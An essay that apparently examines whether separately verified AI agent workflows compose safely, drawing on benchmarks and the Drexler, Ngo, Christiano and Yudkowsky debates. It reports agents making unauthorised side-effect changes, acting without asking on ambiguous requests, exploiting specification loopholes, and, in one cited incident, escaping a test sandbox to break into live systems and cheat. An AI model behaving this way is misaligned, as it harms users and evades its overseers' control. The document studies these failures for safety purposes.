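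The fourth step is the weakest. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, and even the strongest did somewhat worse. This is evidence that better models follow the intended meaning of a specification more closely, at least in ordinary work. It doesn't show that they would find fewer loopholes if they looked. A better planner is probably better at finding both the intended solution and the loophole, so the fourth step needs a further premise about what the planner is trying to achieve.

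### Side effects outside every model

In an example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 office tasks, a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The meeting includes people from partner companies, and the agent sends them new invitations that the user didn't ask for.

Suppose the calendar workflow is proved to change only the event the user named, and the mail workflow is proved never to email outsiders without approval. Both proofs are still correct, but the calendar model contains events and times and no messages, and the mail model covers only messages sent with the mail tool. Adding a frame condition, which says that everything else stays unchanged, wouldn't help either, because it applies only to things in the model.

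The benchmark's checker compares every change an agent makes with a list of changes the user authorised. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked the user what they meant. For example, an instruction to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" is ambiguous when there are two. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

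Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the task involved linked records, such as a recurring meeting or a customer's email with a matching internal ticket. The published breakdown implies that ambiguous requests, rather than the links between tools, account for the whole difference. Excluding ambiguous requests, the rate is about 8% for tasks with linked records and 9% for the others.

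The models were from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. How often a model finished its tasks was a poor guide to its side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each achieved about 88% of the goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls similar cases among coding agents "harmful success", such as when an agent does its job but also deletes unrelated files. Users may miss such damage because they see that the job is done.

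### One word for two things

The same word can also mean different things in different small models. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an instruction to prioritise "VIP traffic", which may mean one thing to a company's networking team and another to its billing team.

Suppose a scheduling workflow uses "meeting" to mean a single date, while a room-booking workflow uses it to mean a weekly series. The user cancels one of 12 dates, and the scheduling workflow records that the meeting is cancelled. The room-booking workflow, whose rule is to release rooms only for cancelled meetings, then releases the room for all 12 dates. People have no room when they arrive on the 11 remaining dates.

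In logical terms, the scheduling proof establishes cancelled₁(m), and the room proof assumes cancelled₂(m). Joining the two proofs requires

cancelled₁(m) ⇒ cancelled₂(m),

which is false here. But if both teams simply wrote cancelled(m), an automatic comparison of guarantees with assumptions would find two identical formulas and pass them. Giving single dates and series different types of identifier would expose the mismatch. Someone who understands both workflows still has to notice that the distinction is necessary.

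Ordinary software has this problem too, but a programmer who connects two systems can test the connection before anyone uses it. A planner may connect two workflows for the first time during a run. It may also write "meeting cancelled" in its memory without specifying whether that means one date or the whole series, and another workflow may read the note a month later. Agents confuse the two even without separate models, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* found this to be a recurring failure.

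### Do mediation and narrow permissions keep the gaps small?

One reply to the argument from planning is that a company can control what the planner can do. It can put every action on protected money or data through a check (full mediation) and give each workflow only the tools it needs (narrow permissions). Cutting a workflow from 30 tools to three reduces the number of possible five-call sequences from 24.3 million to 243.

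Full mediation also makes the proof depend less on the planner. Ciliberto and colleagues show that if an agent can act only through checked calls, engineers can establish once what each tool does, without knowing which agent will use it. This holds only if the mediation works. Krentsel and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped from their test environment and broke into live systems to try to cheat.

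Neither measure would have stopped the unwanted invitations. The workflow needed the calendar tool, and the harmful effect happened inside a permitted call. The check could have blocked it only if someone had recorded that changing an event can notify outsiders. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, lets suppliers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these labels as advisory, so a proof shouldn't rely on them without further evidence.

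Permissions also accumulate. If ten workflows each have three tools and share none, a planner that runs all ten has 30 tools, and the number of possible five-call sequences rises from 243 per workflow back to 24.3 million. The company has to limit both what the planner can use within one run and what it can carry from one run to the next.

The reply therefore works best for a small set of well-understood tools, such as those that change a payment ledger. For open and changing environments, Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirements capture what people want or that the model captures the real world. They recommend monitoring what happens after deployment, limiting the damage, and revising the requirements and models. This is sensible when a company can reverse mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent the first irreversible mistake.

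### What one can certify about the planner

A company could also test how well the planner understands its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studies agents in environments with finitely many states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal may require several things in order, and its depth is the number of things required.

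They first prove that an agent can't be reliable on all goals if it doesn't always act optimally and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone. For any failure rate δ between 0 and 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent's chance of success is less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This can happen when small weaknesses compound. If an agent performs one step at 99% of the best possible success rate, and a goal requires 100 independent repetitions of that step, the agent succeeds only about 37% as often as the best possible agent.

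Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions. Suppose a payment request goes through with probability 0.73, and the agent will make nine requests. For r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a tester asks the agent to choose between aiming for exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. An agent that acts on the true probability chooses r + 1 until r reaches 7, and then chooses r. From this switch, the tester infers that the agent acts as if the probability were between 0.7 and 0.8, and estimates it as 0.75.

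With n requests, and an agent whose success rate on these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the difference between the estimate and P is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

provided that δ is below 0.5. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is less than 0.8 percentage points. The certificate therefore shows that the agent plans with a nearly correct picture of this one transition, even if it is wrong about much of the rest of its environment.

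In a simulated maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The agent was a route-finding program with an incomplete map, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for language models.

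The method has other limits. To decide whether to certify a transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false once it has sent an email that nobody can recall. And certifying the agent's knowledge doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that predicts exactly what a payment will do can still use it to exceed the cap. The tests would be most useful for deciding which links between workflows a planner understands well enough to use without supervision.

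### Bounded services and their overseer

Researchers were debating whether safe parts make a safe whole before language models could run office workflows. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, so nobody would need a single agent that pursues a broad goal. Drexler expected strong optimisation for a narrow task to make a service safer, because abilities the task doesn't need waste resources. An efficient translation program, for example, won't plan routes for vehicles.

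Drexler thought planning could be a service too. In one proposed system for engineering design, some components turn a client's wishes into a specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. The client can then decide what to build. No component has the task of bringing about a particular state of the world.

Drexler left open the possibility that safe services could combine unsafely. He predicted that "unintended, perverse interactions" among services would be routine, and warned that connected services might start to behave like a risky agent. He was optimistic partly because he expected researchers to become familiar with such problems through experience.

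Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. New tasks also require an overseer to combine the services, and Ngo argues that it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them, even if every service was bounded.

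Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree mainly about whether such a system could compete. Ngo doubted that it could, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Writing the comments, for instance, required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time.

Today's agents partly support both views. The workflows are bounded tasks, as Drexler proposed, but one general-purpose model often runs all of them and decides how to combine them. That model is in the position of Ngo's overseer, and verifying each workflow doesn't verify the model's choices. Drexler's design system suggests a partial remedy, in which the model proposes a combination and a person or a separate check approves it before it runs.

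### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Paul Christiano proposed building capable AI from weaker agents that are already aligned, meaning roughly that they try to do what people want. Many copies of a weak agent work together on problems that none could solve alone. Developers then train a new agent to imitate the group, and repeat the process with the new agent.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, objects that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. Suppose many good people each carry out one tiny step of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands the program well enough to tell whether it serves a good purpose. Their goodness then has no influence on the result. Yudkowsky therefore asks for a further premise to explain why aligned parts would produce an aligned whole.

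In replies published with the text, Christiano agrees that aligned agents can together carry out a harmful process, and says he never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. His plan is to start with agents that contain no harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. Whether this is possible depends on how far people can divide intellectual work into small parts, which he hoped to settle with experiments.

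Yudkowsky also raises a problem he calls "X-and-only-X". It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit radio signals. This is the frame condition again, with a side effect that hardly anyone would think to model. Christiano proposes having a smarter agent examine how the weaker one reached its decision, together with methods for finding or ruling out its worst behaviour. He calls both hard problems.

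### Motives and actions

Yudkowsky's objection resembles Owicki and Gries's discovery that separately correct proofs can fail together. In both cases, the inference from parts to whole needs another premise. Owicki and Gries need one process's actions not to interfere with another's proof, while Christiano needs a premise about motives, that combining the agents doesn't create a process that works toward some other end.

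Either premise can be true without the other. An arbiter enforces the cap even if the planner tries to break it, and payments and refunds can lead to overspending even if the planner has no bad motive. So a proof that covers every action the agent could take holds whatever the agent's motives are, and is still needed when they are good.

A planner's motives matter most where no model describes an effect. A planner that tries to do what the user wants might notice the partners on the guest list and ask before moving the meeting, but one that only tries to get a high score has no reason to ask. Instructions alone don't determine which kind of planner a company has. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, all the AI models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases.
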